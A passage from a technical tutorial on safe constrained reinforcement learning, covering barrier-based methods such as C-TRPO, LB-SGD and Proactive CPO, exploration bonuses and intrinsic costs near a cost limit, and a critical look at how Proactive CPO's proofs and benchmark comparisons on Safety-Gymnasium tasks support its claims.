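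Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the method in *Embedding Safety into RL*, uses a recovery phase. The paper reports that C-TRPO can get stuck at the limit if it starts from an unsafe policy and resumes normal training as soon as it reaches the limit. C-TRPO therefore continues the recovery until the cost falls to 80% of the limit (20 if the limit is 25), then trains normally until the cost exceeds the limit again. Control engineers call this gap between switching points hysteresis.

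Noise can start or end a recovery at the wrong time. With the standard error of 12.6, a policy with a true cost of 30 would measure 20 or less in about one batch in five, ending its recovery early. Starting a recovery by mistake can waste a lot of training when the limit is loose. If Hopper's policy at 239.5 were measured above 250, the learner would ignore reward until the measured cost fell to 200.

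### A guarantee that covers the whole of training

The usual cap takes effect after noise has distorted the slope. LB-SGD instead accounts for the uncertainty when choosing each step. Usmanova and colleagues developed it for problems such as tuning a machine without exceeding a temperature limit, where every test gives a noisy reading.

LB-SGD's low estimate of the slack, s_low, is the measured slack minus a margin for error. The method limits the length of each step to

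s_low/(2b + √(M·s_low))

where b is an upper estimate of how fast the constraint changes in the direction of the step, and M limits its curvature. If these estimates hold, at least half of the true slack remains after the update. The method also applies the curvature limit described in the previous section and uses the shorter of the two steps. When s_low falls to zero, so does the step, and learning stops.

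With the illustrative figures, 99% confidence requires a margin of 2.33 standard errors, or about 29 with ten episodes. That is more than a limit of 25, so the learner could never take a step. The confidence also has to cover every update, because a single mistake during training breaks the guarantee. A total risk of 5% over 1,000 updates leaves 0.005% for each, which widens the margin to about 49. Reducing that margin to 5 would take almost 1,000 episodes per update.

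Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD to CMDPs. Their feasibility result requires:

- a policy whose log-probabilities have bounded first and second derivatives,
- a known starting policy with positive slack,
- a parameter change near the limit that always restores slack at some minimum rate, for all nearby constraints at once.

With large enough batches, every policy during training then keeps a slack s of at least a constant times 1/τ, with high probability. The slack matters because the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows as 1/s⁴. The analysis also covers the error from cutting episodes short. At γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, stopping after 1,000 steps changes the discounted cost by at most about 0.004.

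The required batch size grows with τ and also contains the factor (1 − γ)^−(6 + 8m), where m is the number of constraints. At γ = 0.99 with one constraint, this factor alone is 10²⁸. The theorem proves that a learner can stay feasible using only sampled episodes, but its bound is too large to use for choosing a batch size.

The total number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall in return, excluding any shortfall caused by a limited policy class. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with 1/ε⁴ for C-NPG-PDA, which guarantees zero constraint violation only on average. They attribute the difference to safe exploration but leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce it.

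The grid-world experiment also included RPG-PD, a Lagrangian-type method that guarantees feasibility only for the final policy. With a manually tuned step size, RPG-PD stayed feasible throughout, but it needed more samples than LB-SGD to find the best policy. The experiment used softmax policies, which may not meet the exploration condition that the theorem on return requires. The feasibility result doesn't need that condition. Results from a grid world are weak evidence about how these methods would perform with neural networks that control robots.

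### Building the barrier into the trust region

C-TRPO builds its barrier into the trust region as follows. Let s be the current slack and a the estimated increase in cost from an update. The method limits

KL divergence + β·[φ(s − a) − φ(s) + φ′(s)·a] ≤ δ

where φ is a barrier function, φ′ is its slope and β sets the barrier's weight. For φ(x) = −log(x), the bracket becomes −log(1 − u) − u, where u = a/s is the fraction of the slack that the update would use. The bracket is zero when u = 0 and grows without bound as u approaches 1. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use at most about 13.5% of the slack, and less once the KL divergence takes up some of the allowance.

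The experiments in *Embedding Safety into RL* use φ(x) = x·log(x) instead, because it performed better. The table compares the largest permitted increases in cost.

| Slack before the update | Increase with −log(x) | Increase with x·log(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

In the last row, x·log(x) lets one update of the practical version of C-TRPO use all the remaining slack. The exact trust region in the paper's theory doesn't allow this, because it compares the old and new policies in the opposite order and its barrier term becomes infinite at the limit.

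The bracket also grows when an update lowers the cost. With the −log version, one update can increase the slack by only about 15%, so a policy very close to the limit moves away from it slowly. This may partly explain why C-TRPO got stuck after recovering from an unsafe start. The policy can still change in ways that leave the cost the same, within the ordinary KL limit.

With exact costs and a feasible start, no policy in the exact trust region violates the constraint. The paper proves the same for the version with infinitely small steps, provided the policy is flexible enough. The practical algorithm estimates both s and a, so it can cross the limit. Its guarantee is a bound on the cost after one update, similar to CPO's but smaller when the barrier accounts for part of δ.

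The experiments compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best, and its final policies met the cost limit on average, whereas CPO's did not. Over all of training, C-TRPO accumulated noticeably fewer violations than the other high-return methods. P3O had even fewer, but it kept its cost well below the limit and had a lower return.

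The barrier may not be the only reason C-TRPO has fewer violations, since the method also uses the 80% recovery rule. The paper's ablations indicate that the modified trust region and the recovery rule each reduce violations. The paper also reports that performance depends closely on accurate cost estimates. Raising β above 1 began to reduce the return, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence. Noisy slack estimates therefore cause problems even when the barrier is in the trust region.

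### Which guarantees cover training

Yang and colleagues write that Proactive CPO satisfies the constraints throughout optimisation. Their bound on the duality gap doesn't establish this, because it concerns the optimum of the penalised problem and holds for exact costs. The table separates guarantees about the optimum from guarantees about the policies produced during optimisation.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main conditions |
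|---|---|---|
| IPO and Proactive CPO | Return at the optimum | Exact costs, and training that finds the global optimum |
| RPG-PD | Feasibility and return of the final policy | A simulator that can start from any state |
| C-NPG-PDA | Average violation over training | Sufficient exploration |
| CPO and practical C-TRPO | Largest possible overshoot in one update | Accurate estimates of the cost advantage |
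| Exact C-TRPO | Every policy during training | A safe start and exact costs |
| LB-SGD | Every policy during training, with high probability | A safe start, a way back from the limit, and very large batches |

An average over training can hide serious violations. If half the policies are 10 units over the limit and the other half are 10 units under, the average violation is zero. Even LB-SGD's guarantee covers only the expected cost, not the cost of each episode.

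### Recognising the failures in training logs

The most useful quantities to log are the measured cost, the penalty slope applied, and whether the learner was in recovery. OmniSafe logs the slope as `Misc/Penalty`.

| Sign in the log | Probable cause | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| The loss becomes "not a number" after a batch over the limit | The program took the logarithm of a negative slack | Cap or extend the barrier |
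| The slope turns negative and the cost keeps rising | The program used 1/(τs) past the limit | Replace negative values with the cap |
| The slope jumps between almost zero and the cap, or the cost settles far below the limit | Noise makes feasible policies look unsafe | Collect more episodes, or lower the cap while keeping it above λ* |
| The slope stays at the cap from the first update and the cost stays over the limit | The cap is below λ* | Raise the cap or add a recovery phase |
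| Recovery switches on and off every few updates and the return stays flat | The hysteresis gap is small compared with the noise | Collect more episodes or widen the gap |
| LB-SGD's steps stay close to zero | The margin for error uses up the slack | Collect more episodes or start further inside the limit |

The designer can check whether noise is the cause by freezing the policy and running it for, say, 100 episodes. This gives a better estimate of the slack and shows how much the cost varies between episodes. If the standard error of an ordinary batch is as large as the slack, changing τ alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Averaging the cost over the last five batches would reduce the standard error in the example from 12.6 to 5.7 without new data. But the estimate would then be two updates old on average, which brings back some of the delay a barrier should avoid.

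## Adding an exploration bonus near the limit

A barrier penalizes policies near the limit, where the best allowed policy often lies. In the running example, noise made the barrier learner settle at a cost of about 8, although the best policy has a cost of 25. A learner that stays far inside the limit also collects little data near it, so its estimates of cost and return are least reliable for the policies that might be best.

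An exploration bonus is an extra reward for trying things that may teach the agent something. Researchers call it an intrinsic reward because the agent computes it itself, while the extrinsic reward comes from the task. Many intrinsic rewards are for reaching states the agent has rarely visited. Yang and colleagues instead give Proactive CPO a constraint-aware bonus, which rewards actions that strongly affect the cost and is meant to apply only near the limit.

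### How Proactive CPO computes the bonus

Each sampled action first gets a score:

score = |cost advantage| / ((1 − γ)·s)

This score is the size of the action's contribution to the barrier's gradient, without the factors 1/τ and ∇log π. Yang and colleagues compare it to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a distribution responds to its parameters. The comparison is loose because Fisher information is computed from ∇log π, which the score leaves out.

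A softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. An action's share is e^(β·score) divided by the sum of e^(β·score) over the actions, with β = 1 by default. Yang and colleagues don't specify which actions the sum covers, but the natural choice is every action in the batch.

Next, a gate multiplies all the shares by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the slack. The last factor is the weight

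η = ω·G_max/(I_max + ε)

where the designer chooses ω, I_max is an upper bound on the gated share, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The largest possible bonus is therefore about ω·G_max for each constraint. Yang and colleagues leave G_max undefined. It is presumably the largest value of the objective, but this could mean very different things. The expected advantage in the objective is zero for the current policy, whereas the return of a running robot may be several thousand.

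I_max has to be a constant, such as 1. If it were instead the largest gated share in the current batch, the gate would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and mostly cancel out, so the bonus would stay at full strength even far from the limit.

Slack is a property of the whole policy, so every action in a batch has the same s and the same gate. The bonus therefore can't pick out moments when the robot is close to danger. If a policy's average cost is near the limit, the gate has the same value in a safe corner as beside a hazard, and only the cost advantage distinguishes the two. Dividing by s makes the softmax sharper as the slack shrinks, so fewer actions share the bonus, but it doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

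### The two published gates

The 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version of the Proactive CPO paper use different gates. Both rely on the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The preprint's gate is

σ(α·(δ + g))

with a default of α = 0.3 and a small offset δ. The gate in the conference version of Yang and colleagues is

σ(α₁·d − α₂·|g|)

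which depends on the distance from the limit in either direction. The paper's main text gives no values for α₁ and α₂. The table uses α₁ = 0.12 and α₂ = 0.3 as an illustration, with a limit of 25, and ignores the preprint's offset.

| Average cost | Slack | Preprint gate | Conference gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
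| 35 | −10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 45 | −20 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

The preprint's gate is half open at the limit and opens further as the violation grows, so the bonus is strongest for policies that violate the constraint badly. The conference version corrects this with a gate that closes on both sides of the limit.

The conference version also changes the score. In the preprint, the denominator is the larger of the slack and the tiny constant ε. Once the policy is over the limit, the slack is negative, so the denominator is ε. The scores then become very large, and nearly all of the bonus goes to the action with the largest absolute cost advantage. The conference version divides by |g| instead, so the bonus can spread out again as the policy moves away from the limit.

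The two gates also scale differently with the limit. The preprint's gate opens over about the last ten units before the limit, whether the limit is 25 or 450. The conference gate is half open at a distance of (α₁/α₂)·d from the limit, so its width grows in proportion to the limit. With the illustrative values, that distance is 10 for a limit of 25 and 100 for a limit of 250. The designer should keep α₁ well below α₂. If they were equal, the gate would be at least half open for every feasible policy, because the slack cannot exceed d when costs are nonnegative.

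With the default α, the preprint's gate may have been nearly closed by the end of training. Yang and colleagues' four speed-limited robots finished with average costs 10.5 to 19.7 units below their limits, which puts the gate at 0.04 for Hopper and below 0.01 for the other three. Batches with higher costs would have opened it further, but the final policies probably received little bonus.

#### Differentiating through the gate

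An implementer must also decide whether to treat the gate as a constant during an update or as part of what the learner optimises. Yang and colleagues write the bonus as a function of the policy's parameters and include its gradient in the update, which suggests that the gate may change with the policy.

In that case, the preprint's gate rewards the policy for using up slack. Reducing the slack from 10 to 1 makes the gate nine times as large. Suppose the largest bonus in the running example is 5 and the softmax part stays at 1. At the limit, the gate then adds 0.3 × 5/4 = 0.375 to the return from each extra unit of cost, so the barrier has to balance 1.375 instead of 1. At τ = 20, the final slack shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.036. This moves the learner towards the limit, but a slightly larger τ would have the same effect. The cap on the extended barrier's slope must then exceed λ* plus the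 return the gate adds per unit of cost.

Holding the gate constant during each update is safer. The bonus then affects only which actions the policy prefers, as an exploration bonus should.

### Which actions earn the bonus

Suppose the slack s is 5, γ is 0.99, and a batch contains three actions with cost advantages of −2, 0 and +2. Since (1 − γ)·s is 0.05, the scores are 40, 0 and 40. The preprint's gate is 0.18 at this slack.

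| Cost advantage | Score | Softmax share | Share after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| +2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The actions with the lowest and highest cost receive the same bonus because the score uses the absolute value of the cost advantage. The neutral action, whose cost advantage is near zero, receives almost no bonus.

The even split is also fragile. If the third action's cost advantage were 2.1 instead of 2, its score would be 42 and it would receive 88% of the bonus. At a slack of 1, the same difference would give it more than 99.99%. Errors of 0.1 in an estimated cost advantage are easy to make, so chance may often decide which action receives nearly all of the bonus. Lowering β to 0.01 would cancel the factor of 100 from 1/(1 − γ). In the first example, the shares would then be 0.37, 0.25 and 0.37, which only mildly favors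 influential actions.

Cost advantages average zero under the current policy, but they needn't be symmetric. In many tasks, most actions are harmless and a few are high-cost mistakes. Suppose four equally likely actions have cost advantages of −1, −1, −1 and +3. At a slack of 5, their scores are 20, 20, 20 and 60, so the whole bonus goes to the mistake. The bonus then pushes the policy towards higher cost, and only the barrier counteracts it. If the rare actions are instead those that greatly reduce cost, the bonus pushes the policy towards lower cost.

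There is a case for rewarding both directions, because the agent has to try actions that change the cost to learn how it responds, and a high-cost action can be as informative as a low-cost one. The limit applies to the average cost, so a few high-cost actions are allowed as long as the barrier keeps the average down. But this justification doesn't fit the stated purpose of the bonus. Yang and colleagues write that the bonus promotes behaviour that stays feasible "without rewarding unsafe deviations", but the formula doesn't ensure that such deviations go unrewarded.

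#### The missing condition on direction

The preprint of Yang and colleagues contains a sentence that might have resolved this: "We only activate this intrinsic bonus when the policy direction reduces cost." The formula has no such condition, and the conference version omits the sentence. The preceding sentence in the preprint also replaces the gate's condition with δ + g ≥ 0. If δ is the trust-region bound of 0.01, which has the same symbol, this would keep the bonus off until the slack fell to 0.01.

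A condition on the direction of the update wouldn't exclude high-cost actions, because an update can lower the average cost while the bonus still favours the highest-cost action in the batch. The direction also depends on the bonus, so the program would first have to compute the update without it.

Replacing the absolute value with max(0, −cost advantage) would be simpler but would make the original problem worse. In the three-action example, the action with a cost advantage of −2 would receive the whole bonus. A bonus for lowering cost near the limit acts much like a second barrier. It may reduce violations, but it increases the slack.

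The two papers do not specify whether the program uses the sign of the cost advantage, which gate it has, or whether it differentiates through that gate. Anyone who wants to reuse the bonus should check these details in the public code repository linked from the conference version.

### What the proofs establish

Yang and colleagues offer a proposition as evidence that the bonus improves optimisation. Let Ḡ be the barrier objective without the bonus and G the same objective with it. From the same policy π_k, one update maximises G and leads to π_with, and another maximises Ḡ and leads to π_without. Both stay within the same trust region. The proposition states that

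G(π_with) − G(π_k) ≥ Ḡ(π_without) − Ḡ(π_k) + (change in the bonus from π_k to π_with)

The proof assumes that the two new policies earn about the same return and that the bonus "pushes the policy inward", so that π_with has the lower cost. But the proof needed to show that the bonus lowers cost, not assume it, and the four-action example shows that the bonus can raise it.

Even with this assumption, the inequality can hold only when adding the bonus does not change the value of the barrier objective Ḡ. G is Ḡ plus the bonus, so the left side equals Ḡ(π_with) − Ḡ(π_k) plus the change in the bonus, which also appears on the right. After cancelling, the inequality reduces to Ḡ(π_with) ≥ Ḡ(π_without). But π_without is by definition the policy with the highest Ḡ in the trust region, so Ḡ(π_with) can equal Ḡ(π_without) but never exceed it.

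π_with has a higher G than π_without because the update maximises G, which includes the bonus. This only means that a learner given a bonus for certain actions collects more of that bonus. A useful exploration bonus lowers the objective a little now and provides data that lead to better policies later, a benefit that an inequality about a single update can't capture.

#### The price in the duality-gap bound

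A second result limits the harm that the bonus can do. Without a bonus, the barrier gives up at most m/τ in return under the ideal conditions described earlier. The bonus adds ηI_max, or about ω·G_max, for each constraint:

return given up ≤ m/τ + m·ω·G_max

If the bonus can be worth up to 5 units, the learner may prefer a policy that returns 5 units less than the best one but earns the full bonus.

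With τ = 20 and one constraint, the first term is 0.05. If G_max is 50, as in the running example, and ω is 0.01, the second term is 0.5, ten times as large. Yang and colleagues observe that the gap shrinks as τ grows, but it never falls below the second term. Raising τ from 20 to 200 would lower the bound only from 0.55 to 0.505.

The actual loss may be much smaller than this worst case, especially if the gate is nearly closed at the final policy. A designer can remove the term by reducing ω to zero over the last part of training. The learner then keeps what it discovered while the bonus was active, and the final policy maximises the barrier objective alone.

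### What the ablations can tell

Yang and colleagues trained Proactive CPO with and without the bonus on the four speed-limited robots, using six random seeds. They also varied ω on the same tasks and describe performance as robust across its values. They report both experiments only as learning curves and don't state in the preprint's text how much the bonus improved returns or costs. In the conference version, they describe the bonus as important for exploration and leave the details to the online appendix.

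Robustness to ω could mean that the bonus helps over a wide range of weights or that it does very little at any of them. A nearly closed gate would produce the second pattern. Distinguishing the two requires including ω = 0 in the same plot, with enough seeds to detect a small difference.

Tuning also complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues scale the intrinsic reward by a coefficient α and give α = 0.3 as a default that works well on all tasks. But they also write that the best value can vary across scenarios and random seeds, so they tuned it for each setting. A version without the bonus has no such coefficient, so it gets fewer tuning attempts.

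If α was tuned separately for each seed, noise alone could produce an apparent improvement. Suppose that five values of α are equally good and that the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 100. Choosing the best of five runs, one for each value, would raise the reported return by about 116 on average. A fair test would choose α on one set of seeds and report results on another. The evidence that this bonus helps is weak until someone publishes such a comparison.

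### Adding cost where the agent remembers danger

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) adds cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, which is almost the reverse of adding a bonus near the limit. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that many violations happen because the learner underestimates future cost and so treats dangerous actions as safe.

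Noise can make a learner underestimate future cost even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose that two actions both have a true future cost of 10 and that each estimate is independent and equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so its average is 9. A learner that always picks the action with the lower estimate will therefore underestimate the cost. This argument applies less well to policy-gradient methods, which estimate the cost of the current policy, than to methods that choose the minimum directly. Gao and colleagues provide more convincing evidence. They compared the estimates of CPO and a PID Lagrangian method with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that both methods consistently underestimated the cost during training.

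MICE keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in the memory and computes

intrinsic cost = √(sum of 0.001/(distance² + 0.001))

If all ten lie at a distance of 0.1, the intrinsic cost is about 0.95, and if all ten lie at a distance of 1, it is 0.1. The method then normalises these values. The learner adds β times the intrinsic cost to the real cost. Here β is a weight that rises when the cost estimates are too low and falls when they are too high.

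In the update rule, the intrinsic cost works like a safety margin. The new policy must keep its estimated real cost below d − I, where I is the total intrinsic cost it would incur. A policy that avoids remembered hazards can use almost the whole limit, while one that returns to them must stay further below it. Unlike Proactive CPO's gate, this margin depends on where the agent goes as well as on its average cost.

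Gao and colleagues also prove that the largest possible overshoot in one update is smaller than CPO's by I. However, CPO's bound is so loose that subtracting a few units improves it only modestly.

A second theorem states that, for a finite table of states and actions, the cost estimates converge to the correct values. Its proof needs the intrinsic cost to fade to zero, so the formula for β multiplies its previous value by γⁿ at update n. Taken literally with γ = 0.99, this would reduce β to below 1% of its starting value after about 30 updates if the estimates had no bias, and the protection would end early in training. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method reaches the optimal solution, but correct cost estimates alone don't guarantee an optimal policy.

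#### Results with intrinsic costs

The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed tasks, with a limit of 25, ten million steps and six seeds. MICE reduced violations compared with CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, and its return was usually similar or better. Gao and colleagues report no violations during training on the speed tasks. They also present these results as curves, but the intrinsic cost improved constraint satisfaction with both optimisers they tested, CPO and PID control.

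Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the return, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimate equally everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. This test is better evidence than an on-off ablation because it indicates that where the extra cost is added matters, not just its size.

Another comparison used the higher of two separately learned cost estimates, a remedy adapted from ordinary reinforcement learning. This reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, and MICE had fewer violations. The memory requires extra computation because the program has to compare every new state with the stored ones. Using more neighbours made the policy safer but slowed training further.

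MICE doesn't reward exploration, so it can't help a learner that is already too cautious. It also has to visit unsafe states before it can store them in its memory. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when such visits are too dangerous, as in autonomous driving.

### Limiting how much a bonus may distract

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) introduces Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method for controlling the bonus itself. EIPO trains one policy to maximise the task reward plus an intrinsic reward, and another to maximise the task reward alone. The two policies take turns collecting data, and a multiplier α sets the weight of the task reward when they are compared.

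This multiplier, α, works like λ in a Lagrangian method, but it penalizes lost task reward instead of safety cost. If the bonus pulls the exploring policy away from the task, a larger α can correct it. EIPO updates α after each stage in which it improves the exploring policy, so the designer doesn't have to find one fixed weight for all of training.

This scheme does not prevent the agent from violating a cost limit while it explores. It is relevant here mainly because it could replace the fixed ω in Proactive CPO. Comparing the agent with a second policy, trained with the barrier but without the bonus, would show whether the bonus was reducing the barrier objective, and the program could then lower ω automatically. This would require training two policies, and noise in the comparison could make ω unstable.

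### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

In the theory of small CMDPs, where a table can hold every state and action, exploration usually depends on uncertainty. The learner adds a margin of error to each estimated reward, which encourages it to try unfamiliar behaviour, and another to each estimated cost, so that it treats such behaviour as more dangerous. It then looks for the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

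Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the learner has a well-tested policy with a cost of 10. A new policy has averaged a cost of 20 over 16 episodes, and episode costs have a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 10, so a margin of two standard errors puts the new policy's pessimistic cost at 40. This is over the limit, so the learner cannot use the new policy in every episode. But it can choose between the two policies at random at the start of each episode. If it chooses the new one half the time, the pessimistic average cost is (10 + 40)/2 = 25, which just meets the limit.

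After 400 episodes with the new policy, the standard error is 2. If the measured cost is still 20, the pessimistic cost is 24 and the learner can use the new policy all the time. The learner approaches the limit as fast as its data allow, without a separate gate for exploration. Pessimism keeps the learner safe as long as the margins are valid and it starts with a safe policy. The low slack estimate in LB-SGD, described in the previous section, is pessimistic in the same way, but LB-SGD doesn't add optimism about reward.

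Proactive CPO's bonus lacks this link to uncertainty. It depends on how much an action affects the cost, not on how well the learner already knows that effect. An action the agent has tried a million times can get as large a bonus as one it has tried once, so the bonus doesn't fade with experience. A margin of error, by contrast, shrinks with more data, and so does the distortion it causes.

#### Applying the idea to robots

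Neural networks and continuous states make valid margins much harder to compute. *ActSafe* (2024) addresses this by learning a model of how the environment responds to actions. It rewards the agent for exploring where the model is uncertain and uses the same uncertainty to plan cautiously about cost. For tasks with a compact description of the state, the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

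*ActSafe* compares this method with a version that plans using only the model's average prediction, and with OPAX, an exploration method that has no safety constraint. On a pendulum swing-up task, it reports no safety costs for its method during learning, while both alternatives were unsafe. The average-prediction version still had the exploration reward, which suggests that caution about the model's errors kept the agent safe.

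Caution didn't prevent useful exploration either. ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of possible states well, but only ActSafe stayed within the safety boundary. After exploring, the agent could swing up the pendulum well without further training. A pendulum is much simpler than a running robot, and ActSafe needs a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, which Proactive CPO doesn't need. When such a model is available, ActSafe offers a more direct way to explore near a limit than a bonus based on the absolute cost advantage.

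## Testing whether the barrier helped

A designer who adds a barrier will want to know whether a well-tuned Lagrangian method would have done as well. Several published comparisons look stronger than they are, so studying them is a good way to learn how to judge this.

### The speed-limit and circle tasks

Yang and colleagues tested Proactive CPO on two groups of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The first group is the speed tasks, which use the Hopper, Walker, Ant and HalfCheetah robots. The policy observes the robot's position and velocity and controls the torques at its joints. Each cost limit is half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent after 10 million training steps.

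In the circle tasks, a simple point robot or a small car earns reward for moving quickly around a circle while staying close to its line. Boundaries lie to the left and right, and each step beyond either one adds a cost of 1. The cost limit is 100 per episode.

### The main comparison

The conference paper compares seven methods on the speed tasks, with six training runs each. The table shows four of these methods. TRPO-Lagrangian is TRPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The number after each ± is half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

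| Robot (limit) | Measure | Proactive CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | Return | 1,342 ± 59 | 1,307 ± 164 | 1,096 ± 27 | 1,150 ± 58 |
| | Cost | 239 ± 3 | 259 ± 40 | 247 ± 10 | 249 ± 4 |
| Walker (333) | Return | 3,572 ± 271 | 2,785 ± 543 | 3,138 ± 192 | 2,798 ± 155 |
| | Cost | 313 ± 18 | 295 ± 61 | 344 ± 8 | 336 ± 8 |
| Ant (465) | Return | 3,752 ± 228 | 3,444 ± 374 | 3,966 ± 193 | 3,469 ± 47 |
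| | Cost | 449 ± 8 | 467 ± 110 | 505 ± 25 | 460 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | Return | 3,747 ± 167 | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 3,835 ± 427 | 3,373 ± 257 |
| | Cost | 432 ± 16 | 515 ± 294 | 476 ± 29 | 449 ± 4 |

Proactive CPO has the best results here. Of the seven methods, only Proactive CPO and EPO, the exterior-penalty method, have an average cost under the limit on all four robots, and EPO's returns are 17% to 28% lower. Only IPO gets higher returns than Proactive CPO, on Ant and HalfCheetah, and it exceeds the limit on both.

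IPO is a barrier method, but it exceeds the limit on three of the four robots, probably because of noise, large steps or a penalty cap below λ*. A barrier term was not enough to keep IPO feasible, so we can't simply credit the barrier with Proactive CPO's feasibility.

At the optimum, a barrier method can't achieve a higher return than a Lagrangian method, because both maximize return under the same limit and the barrier leaves some slack. Yet Proactive CPO achieved higher returns than APPO on every robot while using less of its cost allowance. It must therefore have found better policies during training, perhaps because of its trust-region update, the exploration bonus or more careful tuning. The barrier may also have improved the path training took, but this table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

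### How much six runs can establish

The return intervals of Proactive CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian overlap on all four robots. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so an interval for the difference itself is a better test. If the runs are independent, the half-width of that interval is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two original half-widths.

| Robot | Lead over TRPO-Lagrangian | Lead over APPO |
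|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 35 ± 174 | 192 ± 83 |
| Walker | 787 ± 607 | 774 ± 312 |
| Ant | 308 ± 438 | 283 ± 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 444 ± 1,643 | 374 ± 306 |

By this test, Proactive CPO clearly leads APPO on all four robots, but TRPO-Lagrangian only on Walker. However, Yang and colleagues used bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the results and are too narrow with only six runs. If they resampled whole runs, correcting for the small sample would widen the margins in this table by about 25% to 45%. The lead over TRPO-Lagrangian on Walker would then fall just short of significance, and only the leads over APPO on Hopper and Walker would remain clear.

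More runs would help. If the true difference on Ant is 308 and the runs vary as much as these did, a test would need about 30 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

An average cost can also be far from the cost of every run. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 515 ± 294, against a limit of 450. Three runs at a cost of 148 and three at 882 would give almost exactly the same figures, though none of them would be a moderate violation. The first three would leave most of the allowance unused, and the other three would exceed the speed limit nearly all the time. A plot with one point per run would show whether this happened.

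### Was the Lagrangian baseline a fair one?

In the preprint by Yang and colleagues, the TRPO-Lagrangian multiplier λ starts at 0, has a step size of 0.01 and can't exceed 2. CUP and FOCOPS, two baselines that compute a policy update and then project it, use the same settings for their multipliers.

A step size of 0.01 is large when costs are in the hundreds. A batch that averages 100 more speeding steps than the limit allows raises λ by 1, which is half its allowed range, and a batch that averages 100 fewer lowers it by the same amount. So λ can swing between 0 and 2 within a few updates, much like the bang-bang multiplier described earlier. The starting value of 0 probably matters less, since two batches that far over the limit can take λ to its cap.

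The spread of the final costs fits this explanation. On Walker, Ant and HalfCheetah, the cost intervals range from ±61 to ±294 for the three methods with these multiplier settings, and from ±4 to ±29 for the other four. Yang and colleagues attribute Proactive CPO's stability to its preemptive penalty, but a steady cost evidently doesn't require a log barrier. EPO has no penalty inside the limit, and its costs are about as steady. APPO, which uses a multiplier with a quadratic term, has narrower intervals than Proactive CPO on three of the four robots.

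The cap puts the Lagrangian baseline at a further disadvantage. In the appendix, λ and the barrier's slope both multiply the same constraint value. λ can't exceed 2, while the barrier's slope at τ = 20 can reach 20, so the barrier can respond ten times as strongly to a violation.

Yang and colleagues also did not include a PID Lagrangian baseline, although they cite the PID paper on the problem of slow multipliers. PID control is the obvious alternative to test because it reduces the same oscillations without a barrier. Comparing Proactive CPO with a badly damped multiplier can show that it improves on that multiplier, but not that a barrier is the best remedy.

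Other baselines may have had different disadvantages. The preprint lists ten update iterations per batch for Proactive CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but only one for CUP, EPO and FOCOPS. If this means those three made only one pass over each batch, they learned less from the same data. PPO-type methods such as EPO normally make several passes. Yang and colleagues also tuned the exploration bonus coefficient separately for each setting, but the preprint describes no similar tuning for the baselines.

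#### An ablation that changes two things

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Yang and colleagues present TRPO-Lagrangian as an ablation of the preemptive penalty, since it uses the same kind of trust region as Proactive CPO. But TRPO-Lagrangian drops both the barrier and the bonus and adds a multiplier with its own settings, so any of these changes could explain the difference in results. Comparing TRPO-Lagrangian with the version of Proactive CPO that has no bonus would come closer to isolating the barrier's effect.

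### Results on the circle tasks

The preprint gives final results on the circle tasks for five methods, again from six runs. The table gives three of them.

| Task (limit 100) | Measure | Proactive CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | Return | 49.5 ± 0.4 | 48.3 ± 3.0 | 47.0 ± 3.4 |
| | Cost | 88.7 ± 4.3 | 101.8 ± 20.0 | 88.5 ± 45.7 |
| Car | Return | 20.1 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.8 | 19.9 ± 0.1 |
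| | Cost | 88.8 ± 1.7 | 107.7 ± 9.7 | 99.0 ± 5.7 |

As on the speed tasks, Proactive CPO had steadier costs and slightly higher returns. On the car task, FOCOPS earned nearly the same return as Proactive CPO and kept its average cost just under the limit. Proactive CPO stayed about 11 units below the limit on both tasks, and that margin may matter more to a cautious designer than the small difference in return.

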